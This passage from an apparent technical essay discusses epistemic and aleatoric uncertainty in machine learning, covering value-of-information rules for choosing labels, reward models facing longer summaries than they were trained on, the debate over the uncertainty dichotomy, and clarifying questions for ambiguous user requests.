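| Label that reveals only the unrelated bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The corrected rule is to choose the observation with the highest value. BALD uses only the first column of numbers, so it gives the unrelated bit the same score as the noiseless label at B. Young calls the subtracted term redundancy, which is misleading because the term is zero for an observation that repeats what the target outcome would show.

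The correction is not entirely new. In these examples, the observation and the target are connected only through the hidden fact, so the value equals the mutual information between the observation and the target outcome. Researchers already use this quantity, called expected predictive information gain, to choose which data to label.

The value can also be negative. In an experiment with Gaussian processes, Young started with two familiar observations and added 30 more, and the epistemic term rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. Young concludes that labelling such data is worth nothing at best. That is true of the epistemic term, but the predictions need not have got worse. On average, more data can't raise the total uncertainty about an outcome, so the aleatoric term must have fallen by at least as much. The familiar data sharpened each hypothesis's prediction, which made the hypotheses easier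 to tell apart.

### A reward model beyond its training comparisons

Suppose a reward model learns from comparisons of summaries under 100 words, and the policy later writes 300-word summaries. People either prefer these long summaries 90% of the time or reject them 90% of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. If judgements of short summaries don't help predict which is true, this is Young's noisy example. Another million comparisons of short summaries would not reduce the 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty, but ten comparisons that each include a long summary would reduce it to less than 0.01 bits on average.

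Real datasets are rarely so cleanly divided, and Young also covers the case where a few training examples are relevant. If one comparison in 100,000 includes a long summary, about 0.30 of the 0.53 bits remain on average after 100,000 comparisons. The number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the share that is relevant.

Judgements of short summaries probably provide some information about long ones, so the complete independence in Young's example is an extreme case. They can also mislead, as they did when the summaries from Eisenstein and colleagues' policies doubled in length.

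Tests on held-out comparisons wouldn't reveal the gap, because those comparisons also contain only short summaries. An ensemble might not reveal it either, since Young's other theorems show that disagreement among its members can vanish while the uncertainty remains. Young proposes a statistical test of whether epistemic uncertainty falls as familiar data accumulate. A fall would show that familiar data can help, but the absence of a detectable fall could just mean that the uncertainty is falling slowly. The test also needs a reliable estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which developers don't have for a large reward model.

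They can find out more directly by having people label some of the policy's current responses. The Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues support this approach, since reward models did poorly when every comparison came from the start of training. Choosing better comparisons from the old pool can't replace new labels, because the old pool contains no long summaries.

### The case for keeping the split

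Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that an available experiment can reduce. On this view, the hidden bit doesn't require a third category. The uncertainty at B is aleatoric in effect for a team that can collect labels only at A, but epistemic for a team that can also collect them at B. Young's three kinds result from applying the ordinary split twice, once for each way of gathering data.

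This defence works if researchers say which model and which data they mean. A claim like "the reward model's epistemic uncertainty is high" is hard to check. Developers can buy labels to test a more specific claim, such as "another 5,000 labels from the same annotators, on the policy's current responses, would halve this reward model's uncertainty".

Without such a statement, even people who calculate the same quantity can disagree about what to call it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a method that measures how much a clarification would reduce the uncertainty of a language model's answer. Its inventors call the result aleatoric because the ambiguity is in the question, while Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call it epistemic because the user can resolve the ambiguity.

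Kirchhof and colleagues criticize the terms but agree that they are still useful when training models, particularly for choosing which examples to label. Recent work on reward models uses them this way. In 2026, for example, Asghari and colleagues used estimates of epistemic uncertainty to select comparisons to label. This method only needs a rough ranking of candidate comparisons, so it can succeed even if its estimates are partly aleatoric. A penalty on uncertain rewards is more affected by such errors, because any aleatoric part of the estimate lowers the reward for both good and bad responses.

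A companion piece, ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, recommends keeping the two terms as shorthand and stating exactly what an estimate is for. It suggests classifying uncertainty by its source, such as an ambiguous sentence or a missing fact, or by the task the estimate serves. The benchmark results support classifying by task, because the evidential networks that were best at ranking their own errors were not the best at declining to answer.

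### Agents that can ask

Kirchhof and colleagues think the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is least useful for language models that talk to users. Their example is the question "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", which has different answers in different countries. The uncertainty is reducible while the model can still ask which country the user means. Once the model stops asking, the same uncertainty becomes irreducible, even though neither the film nor the model's information has changed. It becomes reducible again if the model comes up with another question.

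They propose studying underspecification instead. A request can leave out context, such as the country, or it can leave the task itself unclear. In the second case, the model's prediction is a mixture:

P(answer | conversation) = sum over possible tasks of P(answer | task) × P(task | conversation)

A larger training set wouldn't solve this, because only the user has the missing information. Ambiguous questions are also common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a dataset of Google searches were ambiguous. In another study they cite, the best model recognised ambiguous questions only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and people found just 53% of the follow-up questions helpful. That model was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so that study's results are weak evidence about current systems.

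The proposed remedy is for the model to ask clarifying questions. This resembles active learning, but each answer has to improve the response to this user rather than the model in general, and the user may not know the answer. Too many questions drive people away, but without any, the model either gives a long answer that covers every possibility or assumes a country without telling the user.

Choosing a good question still requires something like the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Asking about the country helps only if the model knows the release dates. Otherwise, the model has to look them up. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the information gain from a clarification, which distinguishes these two cases. Work on model weights had neglected underspecification as a source of uncertainty, but even after accounting for it, we still need to ask what a given piece of information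 would resolve.

Some uncertainty will remain after the questions. Kirchhof and colleagues would like the model to describe it in words, giving the possible answers, the reason it can't decide between them and what would settle the matter. They accept that a number is better when another program reads the output, such as a monitor that blocks every answer whose uncertainty is above a threshold.
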